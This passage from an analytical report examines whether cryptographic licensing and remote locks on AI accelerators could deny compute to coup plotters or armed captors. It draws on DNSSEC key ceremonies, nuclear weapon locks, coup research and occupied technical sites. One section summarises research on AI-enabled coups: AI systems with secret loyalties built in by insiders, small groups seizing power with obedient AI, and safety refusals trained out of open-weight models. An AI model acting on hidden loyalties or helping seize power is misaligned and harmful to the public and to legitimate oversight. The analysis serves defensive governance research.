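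The root zone also illustrates expiry. At each ceremony, staff normally sign nine sets of keys, one for each 10-day slot in the following quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so the signatures would run out if the ceremonies stopped. ICANN warned that without a successful ceremony, signature checks would begin to fail in July 2020 and cause widespread outages. In that sense the system fails closed, like an accelerator whose operating license has expired.

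ICANN weakened the arrangement in advance to guard against an outage. Its staff held a ceremony without the usual quorum in the room and signed nine months of keys instead of three. IANA permits such reserves in an emergency if the operator releases them only on schedule. Keyholders for AI chips would probably face similar pressure to sign licenses in advance during a war or an epidemic, and a captor could then use those licenses.

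A captor might not need the root key, which is used only four times a year. The key in daily use is in Verisign's signing systems, where the ceremony does not protect it. Verisign receives the signed sets after each ceremony so that it can publish the root zone without further help. Anyone who seized its signing systems could therefore sign false entries until the last of those sets expired. In normal operation, the policy requires every signature to expire within 180 days.

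### Replacing a key after a break-in

Davies says the operator's sites are designed mainly to prevent undetected access, because the operator can replace the root key if it detects a break-in. The operator doesn't claim that the sites could keep out an army. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers both a stolen key and a lost one.

Replacing a stolen key is a sensible defense for the root zone. The stolen key lets the captor sign forged lists, but he still has to get other people's computers to fetch them. He could do that on networks he controlled, but users elsewhere would still receive the genuine list from the 12 organizations that run the root servers. Once a computer stops trusting the stolen key, the forgeries no longer work on it.

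The change takes a long time because computers worldwide must first accept the new key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, describes the latest planned replacement. The new key appeared on the root servers in January 2025 and began signing about 21 months later, on October 11, 2026. ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of problems on some systems. It intends to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. An emergency replacement would be quicker but would presumably break more systems.

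Replacing a key does much less against someone who has seized accelerators than against someone who has seized a root zone facility. The root zone's users are outside the seized building and want to reject forged signatures, whereas the captor of a data center wants his chips to accept them and can refuse any update that changes the key. If he had stolen enough license-signing keys, replacing them at other sites would protect those sites but would not restore control of the chips he holds.

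Both ceremony sites are in the United States, so a captor who controlled the country could take both. Davies asks in the same slides whether more sites would help, and notes that each would be another place to attack. He also raises the idea of storing a spare root key elsewhere, and of replacing some travel with electronic sharing of the essential elements. That would make the crypto officers' situation more like that of the recovery holders, whose cards are already far from the sites.

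### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, and soldiers can't arm the weapon without its code. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists, and rogue or pressured American troops among the threats the lock guards against. The original concern, however, was America's allies, some of whom had American weapons on their territory, so the lock was meant from the start to stop people who might already have the weapon.

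After a theft, the lock stays locked unless someone enters the code. It needs no outside signal, so the thief gains nothing by cutting communications. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, early models used four-digit codes and later ones used six-digit codes. Some versions also stop accepting codes after a limited number of wrong attempts.

That limit matters more than the extra digits. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, and a thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. If the weapon locked him out after ten attempts, he would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the code.

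*Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of a US Defense Department manual, defines use control as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use", so a lock doesn't have to hold forever. The delay is valuable if troops are searching for the weapon in the meantime, but without a recovery force, a well-equipped thief can use the time to take the device apart.

Sastry and colleagues cite these weapon locks as a precedent for multiparty control of AI chips. The precedent is encouraging in one respect, because a lock can prevent whoever holds a weapon from using it when the code is kept elsewhere. But a weapon can stay locked for decades at no cost to its owner, while a data center earns money only when it runs. Its keyholders would have to keep sending fresh permission, and each delivery is an opportunity for error or coercion. A recovery force is also less likely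 to arrive if the data center's captor has taken over the army.

### Farm machinery taken from Melitopol

The best-known account of a remote lock used on looted equipment comes from Russian-occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had emptied a farm-equipment dealership there of 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

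CNN attributed the story to a Ukrainian businessman in the area, whom it did not name for his safety. He said the machines' GPS equipment had shown where they went. The removal of the machines fits the wider pattern of looting in occupied Ukraine, but the claim that the lock worked rests largely on this one source. The claim is plausible, since modern farm machines have satellite positioning and data connections, but the incident is not a documented test of the lock.

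If the account is right, the lock worked because someone outside the occupied city held the key and the thieves left the machines connected. If a lock needs an "off" signal to engage, a captor who knows about it can prevent that by removing the antenna first. The same businessman said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that even selling the harvesters for parts would bring in money. No published account appears to settle whether the consultants succeeded.

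A data center would differ from other loot because its captor may want to use the machines where they are, with the original staff, and has a strong reason to study the machines' connections before the manufacturer reacts.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Their largest buyer is TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most leading AI chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely.

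The only evidence that a remote shut-off exists is Bloomberg's account from unnamed people familiar with the matter, though the account is detailed and Bloomberg is an established news organization. The companies declined to comment. How the shut-off works and who is authorized to use it are not public. It is also unclear whether the machines would stop if an invader cut their connections before anyone sent the command.

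TSMC's dependence on outside help is better established. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but the dependence is well known in the industry.

The need for spare parts and expert maintenance acts somewhat like an expiring license. ASML can withhold both without access to a seized lithography machine, and a captor can't copy them like a password. But they don't run out on a fixed date, and a captor could stockpile parts or force local engineers to work. Accelerators also need far less specialized care than lithography machines. Many would fail during a months-long occupation, but enough would probably keep working to be useful.

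### What Nvidia's chips can and can't do

Nvidia says its accelerators have no remote lock and shouldn't have one. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

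Reber argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would look for. He accepted optional software that a device's owner controls, such as the service that finds or wipes a lost phone. Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose a built-in switch, since Chinese customers would avoid chips that the US government could turn off. The statement still describes the company's declared policy, and no public evidence of a hidden switch has appeared.

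Nvidia has been more willing to help customers show where their chips are. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location-verification software, which would be available first on its Blackwell chips. The software relies partly on signal timing.

Such location-checking software would be of little use to a keyholder in an armed seizure. The chips wouldn't have moved, so an accurate check would confirm that they were in the approved building. The captor could also uninstall the software. Location checks are meant to detect smuggling, in which a chip approved for one country ends up in another.

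The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House, has the same purpose. As introduced, it would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The department would also study further security mechanisms.

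The bill's original text doesn't require a remote shut-off, an expiring license or a quorum of keyholders. Even if every exported accelerator complied, a captor could keep using those in a seized building. The bill could make stronger locks easier to add later, since manufacturers would have to build some protected means of reporting on a chip. But a data center's foreign keyholders would remain vote-only.

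### Who else could use the lock

A remote lock that can disable stolen equipment can also disable equipment still in its owner's hands. The writer Cory Doctorow raised this objection to the Melitopol story in May 2022, arguing that if a manufacturer can disable a stolen harvester in Chechnya, hackers can try to disable harvesters everywhere, and a government can order the manufacturer to do it. The potential damage would be larger for AI chips, since hospitals, banks and armed forces may come to depend on the same few models.

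Proponents mainly reply that authority over the lock can be divided, so that no manufacturer or government can use it alone. They also point to Buterin's identical weekly signatures, which would keep the signers from singling out an enemy or a competitor.

Dividing authority doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip. Reber's statement cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government planned to split each device's decryption key between two agencies, so that neither could listen in alone. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the scheme by forging a short checksum, without obtaining either half of a key.

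The other reply is to have licenses expire locally. A hacker who steals the signing key for a remote off-switch can stop every machine at once with one forged message, whereas a stolen key for expiring licenses can only keep machines running. To stop the machines, the hacker has to prevent the keyholders from signing new licenses. Under a 5-of-9 rule with weekly licenses, that means keeping five keyholders offline until the current licenses run out, which gives everyone else several days to respond.

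That is an improvement, but the protection depends on the design. In designs that erase the allowance when power fails, a machine that restarts during the attack needs a new license immediately. Expiry also doesn't prevent abuse by the keyholders. Any five of the nine could stop a lawful operator by not responding, without giving a reason.

A longer license would give the operator more time to find another solution or take the keyholders to court, but it would also let a captor do more computation before the license expired. If licenses lasted 90 days, about as long as one root-zone signing cycle, the site with 100,000 accelerators considered earlier could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations on a single renewal. That is more than four times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5.

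## Studies of coups: how quickly they are decided and what refusal can do

How long a license can safely last depends on how soon the captor needs the machines. In some of the best-known coup attempts, officers and officials decided within hours or days which side would win. Successful plotters then needed months or years to secure their control. A weekly license may expire too late to affect the first period but could matter a great deal in the second. Research on coups also suggests that vote-only keyholders have a better chance than the technical evidence implies. Some coups have collapsed after a person with no physical means of stopping them publicly refused to accept them.

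### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The two political scientists merged 14 earlier lists, looked for evidence of 1,259 alleged coups, and rejected almost two thirds of them. They ended up with 457 attempts:

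| Region | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 87 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 70 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 33 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 33 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 4 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |

The European figure is based on too few attempts to be reliable, since one more success would have raised it to 42 percent. Rich countries have had few coups, which makes the danger to their data centers hard to estimate. *Coup failure*, the German broadcaster DW's analysis of the 2016 attempt in Turkey, also gives an overall success rate of about half but puts the chances higher in smaller and less advanced societies.

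Other researchers count coup attempts differently. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), found 471 between 1950 and 2000, more than Powell and Thyne found in a period ten years longer. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois also records conspiracies that the authorities stopped in advance. Powell and Thyne leave these out, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. If police arrested a group the night before it planned to storm a data center, the Cline Center could therefore include the case, while Powell and Thyne would not.

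On August 29, 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added a coup attempt in Niger to their dataset and promised to record the outcome within a week. They also announced substantial revisions to the whole dataset, so the totals may change.

These figures leave out several kinds of attackers that might seize a data center. Powell and Thyne exclude foreign invasions, rebel offensives and self-coups, in which a leader already in office takes powers that the constitution doesn't allow. They removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate events. A president who sent troops to take over a private company's accelerators would therefore not count as a coup plotter, although the company's keyholders would still face soldiers.

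### Days to decide, months to consolidate

The seven-day rule sorts coups by outcome and provides little evidence of how long they last. Powell and Thyne call it "somewhat arbitrary", and their article lists no durations. Concluding from their data that failed coups end within a week would also be circular, because the rule counts any coup whose leaders held power for longer as a success.

Individual cases are more informative about timing. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a military historian's review of Singh's book, discusses four of the failures below. Singh described the Spanish one in an interview for the *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, a guide to coup reporting from the American radio program On the Media.

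| Failed attempt | Time until it collapsed | What helped turn people against it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | 3 to 4 days | The emperor ordered the army to suppress it |
| Germany, July 1944 | Less than a day | The radio announced that Hitler was alive |
| Spain, February 1981 | Less than a day | The king opposed it on television |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | 3 days | Boris Yeltsin's supporters portrayed the plotters as weak and isolated |
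| Turkey, July 2016 | Less than a day | The president reached the public through an aide's phone |

Five famous failed coups show that a coup can be over before a weekly license runs out, though they can't establish a typical duration. Suppose soldiers seize a site at a random point in the weekly cycle and keep the power on. The current license has a 6 in 7 chance (86 percent) of covering their first day and a 4 in 7 chance (57 percent) of covering their first three days.

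With daily licenses, no seized site could run for three days on its existing authorization. To deny a captor computing power while the outcome was still uncertain, keyholders would need licenses that lasted a day or less.

However, the plotters may not need a data center in those first days. Singh told On the Media that coup plotters target television stations, parliament, bridges and airports, partly because holding these places makes them look like the new government. An AI cluster has no such symbolic value. Unless the plotters' own forces depend on it, they might leave it alone until they have won.

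Coup leaders would have more use for AI compute while consolidating power than during the coup itself. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) find in *Coups and Constitutional Change* that a successful coup has a 42 percent chance of leading to a new constitution, so many new rulers go on to rebuild the state's institutions. They may also face an economic crisis. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Tucker and Aya (2026) estimate that coups reduce economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years. They find that economic sanctions are an important reason in many cases.

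A government in that position might want AI to monitor opponents or replace officials who had resigned. A lock that held for several months could deny it much of that help. At the assumed rate of one hour per chip, a captor would need 42 days to unlock a large site. That is too slow to help in a coup that lasts three days, but soon enough to help a regime that has to survive its first year.

### Coups as contests of expectation

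Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each participant does best by doing what the others do. An officer who joins the losing side may be imprisoned or executed, so he looks for signs of what his colleagues will do. Singh rejects two common explanations of why coups succeed. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skillful side wins. The other treats it as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

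In a simple example, each of ten unit commanders will join a coup only if he expects at least five of the other nine to join. If they all expect the others to stay loyal, nobody joins and the coup fails, but if they all expect the others to join, everyone does and it succeeds. The commanders have the same weapons and political opinions in both cases, and only their expectations differ.

Singh tested the theory on his database and on seven coup attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. His publisher reports 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Orbach, most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little influence on which side they took. They said they considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and backed the likely winner. Their testimony is imperfect evidence because an officer who chose the winning side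 out of conviction might remember things differently from one who needed to excuse a mistake. But it is consistent with events in Moscow in 1991, when the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin's supporters and still canceled their attack on parliament because they doubted their troops would obey.

This explains why plotters want to control broadcasting. Singh says they should announce that they have already won, even if they haven't, because commanders who believe this will help make it true. He also finds that coups led by senior generals are more likely to succeed, because generals have the connections to convince other officers. A named general who appears in person is more convincing than an anonymous statement like the one the plotters in Turkey had a newscaster read.

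### What a public refusal can add

If officers act on what they expect others to do, a keyholder with only a vote can still affect the result. By refusing, a board or regulator tells people that the captor's orders are illegal and that at least one institution has not given in. The audience includes the site's engineers, undecided military units, the electricity company and foreign governments.

A simple calculation shows how this could change an engineer's decision. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Singh. Suppose she expects a loss of *a* from prosecution if she obeys and the coup fails, and a loss of *b* from the new rulers if she refuses and it succeeds. If *p* is the probability of success, she does better to refuse when:

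(1 − p) × a > p × b, or equivalently p < a ÷ (a + b)

If the new rulers' punishment for refusing would be three times as bad as prosecution for obeying, she refuses only when she puts the coup's chances below 25 percent. If a public ruling that the work is illegal doubled the penalty she expected for obeying, the cutoff would rise to 40 percent. The ruling might also lower her estimate of the coup's chances by convincing her that other people will refuse.

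This reasoning fails when a soldier is pointing a gun at her. He can shoot her even if the coup later collapses, so a lower chance of success doesn't make refusal safer. A keyholder's vote is therefore likely to have more effect on people outside the building, such as a supplier, a grid controller or the commander of the nearest loyal regiment.

The best historical evidence for the power of refusal comes from the Spanish king and the Japanese emperor. Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. In Tokyo, Orbach writes, the rebels' supporters in the army leadership were at first better placed than their opponents, and undecided officers considered joining. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the generals to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself, after which nobody important could support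 the rebels.

Neither monarch had to operate a lock. But officers regarded Hirohito as divine, and Juan Carlos was a king addressing his own armed forces. A compute regulator would have nothing like their authority. Singh concludes that civilians matter in a coup only if they have a strong influence on officers, and few company board members would have it.

Turkey is a more useful comparison for keyholders because some of those who refused to support the coup were rivals of the president they defended. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) explain that Turkey's opposition parties still had a chance of winning elections, which gave them a reason to oppose the coup rather than risk an uncertain future under military rule. They attribute the coup's failure to its lack of political support, popular support and access to the media. A joint refusal by keyholders from competing parties, or from countries that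 usually disagree, might be more convincing than one from a board of the president's friends.

The refusal would also have to be public and fast. Singh distinguishes information that many people receive privately from common knowledge, which everyone has and knows that everyone else has. A confidential email to the operator about its failed license application would do little to help an engineer judge whether her colleagues will refuse too. Keyholders could prepare a statement in advance and arrange for broadcasters in several countries to carry it. In Turkey, the plotters shut down CNN Türk only after President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had used it to address the nation.

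### The case for force and command

Singh's critics doubt that expectations explain so much. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases are from one country and that his data start in 1950, which leaves out the Japanese and German attempts. Orbach argues that ideology determined what officers would believe in both of those attempts. The German plotters kept insisting that the whole army was with them, but the claim was no longer credible once people knew that Hitler was alive. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that several coups have failed even though the plotters controlled the national broadcaster.

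The rival account, which Singh calls "coups as battles", is usually associated with the strategist Edward Luttwak, who stresses speed, secrecy and tactical skill. But in the revised *Coup d’État*, Luttwak describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and says coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. He also thinks seizing a radio station gains little in an age of social media. Singh and Luttwak both expect most coups to end without a real battle, and they differ mainly over whether strength or the appearance of strength does more to prevent one.

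Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026) gives a newer version of the case for force. Its mathematical model also treats a coup as a coordination problem, but only among people whose support could decide the outcome. Their influence depends on weapons, command and proximity, and adding people without these makes no difference. Under this model, a thousand engineers who signed a protest would matter less than one colonel with tanks near the presidential palace. In Turkey, crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and Orbach believes they played a large part in the coup's defeat. That is a problem for a model in which numbers alone don't matter, although the crowds weren't the only force opposing the coup.

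Capozza also explains the 50 percent success rate by arguing that plotters wait to act until their chances justify the risk of execution. The rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept rather than how well governments defend themselves. If he is right, compute locks shouldn't be judged by whether coups fail more often after the locks are introduced. If plotters act only when they expect at least an even chance of success, and locks reduce one group's chances from 60 to 30 percent, that group would not attempt a coup. The coups that still took place could succeed as often as before.

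The two accounts lead to similar advice for keyholders who can only vote. Their refusal has to influence people who have weapons or command forces, either by changing what those people expect or by giving them an order they still recognize.

### Guards with a reason to resist

A keyholder's refusal is more useful if armed people near the site are willing to defend it. Governments often counterbalance their armies by maintaining separate forces that could oppose a coup. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data on state security forces and 16 case studies, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers an incentive to resist. Making it harder for different forces to coordinate was less important.

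This suggests that a data center's guards need a reason to fight, or at least to refuse to open the gate, as well as a separate command and radio network. A unit that the army would abolish after a coup has such a reason, but private guards who expect the new government to renew their contract may not. Even a short standoff could help if the site's license were about to expire. It would also show other officers that the plotters were not fully in control.

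The same policy can also lead to more coup attempts. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2020) studied presidential guards, militarized police and militias, and concluded that resentment of these forces within the regular army can provoke new coups. Her dataset covers 110 countries over fifty years, according to an interview on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The finding concerns the defense of whole governments, and no one appears to have tested it on individual technical sites. An elite force guarding a national AI cluster might well deter the army from seizing it, but that force would then be in the best position to seize it.

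### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

Vote-only keyholders rely entirely on people who might disobey orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did their work instead, a very small group, or even one person, could take power without persuading them.

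They describe three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. People inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others later deploy, including military robots. A few insiders could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, develop weapons, persuade people or attack computer networks.

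Loyal AI systems would have a large effect on a coordination contest. If they replaced eight of the ten commanders in the earlier example, a captor would have eight units without having to persuade anyone. A king's broadcast would have no effect on those units, because the systems' developers would have trained them to obey one person. The other two commanders might hear the regulator's refusal and believe it, but they couldn't change the outcome by staying away.

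Inside a data center, AI that handled maintenance and job scheduling would leave fewer engineers whose refusal could stop the work. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to enforce rules against the misuse of their systems. Under such rules, an AI model might refuse to help with a coup, which could replace some of the lost human resistance. But a captor with readable weights might be able to train the refusal out of the model, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat.

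A lock on compute is more valuable in this situation because the captor's workforce needs accelerators. Suppose one copy of a capable model occupies eight accelerators and can work on 50 tasks at once. A site with 100,000 accelerators could then handle 625,000 tasks at once. If the lock left only 1,000 accelerators working, the captor could handle only 6,250. Depending on how good the model was, the full site might replace much of a national bureaucracy, while 1,000 accelerators might cover a few offices.

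The lock would not stop drones and robots that carried their own chips, or copied weights running elsewhere. It would also do little against leaders who already controlled enough keys, and Davidson and his coauthors worry as much about heads of government and AI companies as about outsiders. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert all of them. This resembles counterbalancing, except that a rival AI system's resistance would depend on how its developer had built it rather than on career fears.

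Their argument concerns AI that is more capable, or more widely deployed in armies and governments, than any that past plotters could use. None of the attempts that Powell and Thyne counted between 1950 and 2010 depended on machines to replace soldiers. Powell and Thyne also count only attempts by plotters from within the state, which would exclude an AI company's chief executive who seized power with the company's own systems. The historical success rate is therefore no guide to how often a coup that relied on AI would succeed, and we can't learn from the records how much human cooperation it would still need.

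Past coups may also be a poor guide to how long a coup carried out with AI systems would last. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 gave up after three days largely because they expected their troops to disobey. A commander whose force consisted of AI systems trained to obey would have no such doubts, so a coup that had already lost its human supporters might continue for as long as the accelerators kept running.

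## Case reports: technical sites held by armed forces

In recent years, armed groups have occupied a satellite station, telecom data centers and a nuclear power plant. They usually needed help from the staff, some of whom refused. Refusal mattered most when the occupiers couldn't do the work without the staff.

| Case | What the captor needed | Who refused | What the equipment did |
|---|---|---|---|
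| Türksat satellite station, Turkey, 2016 | Technicians to cut television channels | The staff on duty | Most channels stayed on the air |
| Telecom data centers, Myanmar, 2021 | Wire cutters, then obedient companies | Some staff, and later Telenor | The internet went down, and Telenor's network got new owners |
| Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Ukraine, since 2022 | Trained reactor operators | Many staff and Ukraine's regulator | The reactors stopped supplying electricity, but one stayed hot against the regulator's orders |
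| Soviet nuclear briefcases, 1991 | Officers to pass on and obey orders | Reportedly three service commanders | No launch order is known |

### Türksat and the broadcasters, July 2016

Türksat, Turkey's state satellite operator, relays television channels from a campus outside Ankara. In December 2016, its managers described the night of that year's coup attempt to a parliamentary commission. The unrevised transcript from Turkey's parliament, the TBMM (2016), gives the most detailed account. The managers had reason to present their staff as heroes, but they also described what had gone wrong.

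The plotters first took the Ankara studios of the state broadcaster, TRT. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Turkey, one journalist killed, several newsrooms seized in attempted coup* (2016) reports that soldiers forced a news anchor, Tijen Karaş, at gunpoint to read their statement. In Singh's account of coups, such a broadcast helps persuade undecided officers that the plotters have already won.

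Türksat's engineers took TRT off the air about ten minutes after the statement, broadcast at 00:13. TRT sent its signal to the satellites from its own station, so Türksat couldn't stop it on the ground. The engineers began preparing a stronger signal to drown it out but decided this would take too long. Instead they switched off the transponders, the parts of the satellites that relayed TRT. They restored the channel once the plotters had lost control of it.

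The soldiers had TRT's studio, anchor and transmitter, but lost their satellite audience because Türksat controlled equipment that the soldiers at TRT couldn't reach. Türksat's engineers were in much the same position as a distant keyholder with a remote off-switch, except that their campus was within reach of a helicopter.

Two helicopters arrived at 00:47. One fired on the gate and the other landed about 14 soldiers, or 13 according to Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt Ali Karslı*. The soldiers shot at an approaching car, killing one unarmed employee and fatally wounding another. Four of them entered the control station and collected the staff's phones. They ordered the staff to cut every channel except TRT, apparently not knowing that TRT was already off the air.

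One employee turned off the feed to a wall of monitors and told the soldiers that the channels were down. The trick worked until a soldier switched on a separate television and saw that programs were still running. Even then, the soldiers didn't know how to cut the channels themselves. Staff heard them asking on the phone why their technical team hadn't come.

Accounts differ about what happened to that team. Türksat's lawyer told the commission that at around 2 a.m. police outside the campus arrested four civilians who couldn't show company identity cards. Daily Sabah's *FETÖ-linked technicians tried to cut satellite TV during coup attempt* (2016) reports that four technicians at the compound tried to cut the broadcasts. The newspaper's trial report, *FETÖ's engineers who helped pro-coup troops stand trial* (2017), describes five civilians who accompanied the troops.

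Whether the technicians reached the controls matters for judging the staff's refusal. If the police stopped them on the road, the arrests may have saved the channels, but if they reached the controls and failed, the system's complexity protected it even from people with relevant training. The trial report credits how complicated it is to end a satellite broadcast, along with public resistance. SpaceNews (2017), citing Turkey's state news agency, reports that a court gave life sentences to eight former soldiers and five civilians, but the convictions don't settle whether the technicians reached the controls.

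After failing to cut the channels, the soldiers moved their captives out and asked for an air strike. Four bombs hit the campus between 03:12 and 03:18. Türksat kept spares of its most important equipment, and its general manager told the commission that all television broadcasts were working by 10 a.m. and the company's other communications by noon. The transport minister claims in Türksat (2017) that there were no interruptions, but the general manager had acknowledged losing a few services.

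The staff's refusal therefore helped keep the channels running for the 2 hours and 25 minutes between the landing and the first bomb. Engineers in an AI data center might be able to deceive a captor for longer. Anyone can see whether a television channel is on, but a large training run can fail for many ordinary reasons, and a soldier couldn't easily tell sabotage from a broken network card. That advantage would disappear if the captor brought his own engineers.

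The Turkish coup plotters sent soldiers to several broadcasting sites. According to Daily Sabah, soldiers landed by helicopter in an Istanbul football stadium with technicians, then hijacked a bus to take the technicians to TRT's Istanbul building and the satellite television company Digitürk. At CNN Türk, soldiers removed the presenters, but the channel kept showing its empty studio. *Turksat/CNN-Turk HQ hit in coup attempt* (Forrester, 2016) reports that the channel was back on the air within hours.

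### Myanmar's telecom companies, from February 2021

Myanmar's army had an easier task because it wanted to shut down the whole internet. Soldiers arrived at telecom data centers before dawn on February 1, 2021, with rifles and wire cutters. The Japan Times (2021) reports that they ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet and that they cut wires without knowing what they were.

Potkin and McPherson (2021) spoke to employees of three companies for their Reuters investigation, *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector*. The employees showed them photographs of severed cables. At one data center where employees resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors, according to a person briefed on the raid. Resistance was unlikely to keep the network on, because the soldiers could cut a cable without anyone's help.

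Most of the internet was back within hours. The army then needed the companies to run the network, blocking activists' phone numbers and banned websites while keeping other customers connected. The new rulers also needed some online services themselves, and in late April they began to let operators unblock banking apps, then services such as Gmail and Microsoft Office.

The companies mostly obeyed. A few days after the coup, the communications ministry ordered mobile operators to shut down their data networks, and the Norwegian company Telenor complied. *Myanmar: Nation-wide Internet shutdown deepens human rights crisis following military coup* notes that Telenor cited local law and its employees' safety. National connectivity fell to 16 percent of its usual level that afternoon. An industry source told Potkin and McPherson that everyone knew soldiers could come back and cut the wires if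 a company refused.

Telenor refused to activate equipment that would let Myanmar's authorities intercept its customers' communications. Officials had been pressing companies to install such equipment since late 2020, before the coup. In a statement about its withdrawal, Telenor called activation unacceptable because the equipment was subject to Norwegian and international sanctions. In July 2021 it announced that it would sell its Myanmar business to the Lebanese investment firm M1 Group for $105 million.

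The new rulers then used their control over the sale to influence who bought the business. Reuters' *Telenor sale of Myanmar unit stalls as junta seeks local buyer participation* (2021) reports that they wanted a local company to own at least part of it and had barred senior telecom executives from leaving the country. They later rejected a sale to M1 alone and privately approved M1's partnership with the Myanmar firm Shwe Byain Phyu, three sources told Reuters. Telenor completed its exit in March 2022, 13 months after the coup.

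It is unclear how much of the interception system was already in place. Activists told DVB, a Myanmar news organization, that Telenor had installed an interception gateway. In its reply, the company addressed only activation, so both accounts could be true.

Telenor's managers at headquarters were beyond the army's reach and could refuse its demands without facing guns. But they controlled the network only through a local company, and Myanmar's rulers could decide who owned that company. A foreign cloud provider would have the same weakness. If the network had needed a cryptographic signature from Oslo every week, taking ownership of the local company would not have been enough to keep it running. The army might then have demanded the signing key as a condition of the sale, while Telenor's executives in Myanmar were still unable to leave the country.

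### Zaporizhzhia: operators who can't walk away

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine on March 4, 2022. With six reactors, it is the largest in Europe. The Ukrainian staff kept operating it under the troops' control. On March 6, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relayed a report from Ukraine's nuclear regulator that the plant's managers needed the Russian commander's approval for every action, including technical decisions about the reactors.

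Someone has to keep cooling a reactor even after it is shut down, so walking out would have endangered the staff's own families, many of whom lived in the neighboring town of Enerhodar. An idle AI accelerator endangers nobody, so a data center engineer could refuse to work without risking an accident. The captor could also let less experienced people try to run the accelerators, because the worst likely result is damaged equipment.

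Pressure on the staff increased as the occupation continued. A Russian patrol detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, on September 30, 2022, and released him three days later. President Vladimir Putin declared the plant Russian federal property that October, and a new Russian operating company pressed employees to sign contracts with it. In February 2024, the plant's Russian management barred employees of the Ukrainian operator. By then the IAEA was reporting about 4,500 staff, compared with more than 11,000 before the war. The Russian company had filled some of the vacancies with its own people.

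The shortage of trained staff was only one obstacle to running the reactors. Fighting repeatedly cut the plant's power lines, and the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water. The last working reactor stopped supplying electricity in September 2022, and no reactor supplied either country's grid through 2025. Russia held the plant for years without getting electricity from it, but it isn't possible to say how much of that was due to the staff who refused to cooperate.

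In June 2023 Ukraine's regulator ordered all six reactors into cold shutdown, the state in which they need the least cooling. The Russian management kept one in hot shutdown to produce steam, and the six were not all cold until April 2024. The regulator kept its legal authority throughout, but it was only a vote-only keyholder, because the plant's operators answered to someone else and could work the valves and control rods without its consent.

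### The Soviet nuclear briefcases, August 1991

The attempted coup in Moscow separated formal authority from physical control in a different way. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a portable terminal known as a nuclear briefcase. It connected its holder to a special network, through which he could send the General Staff permission to launch, but it had no launch button.

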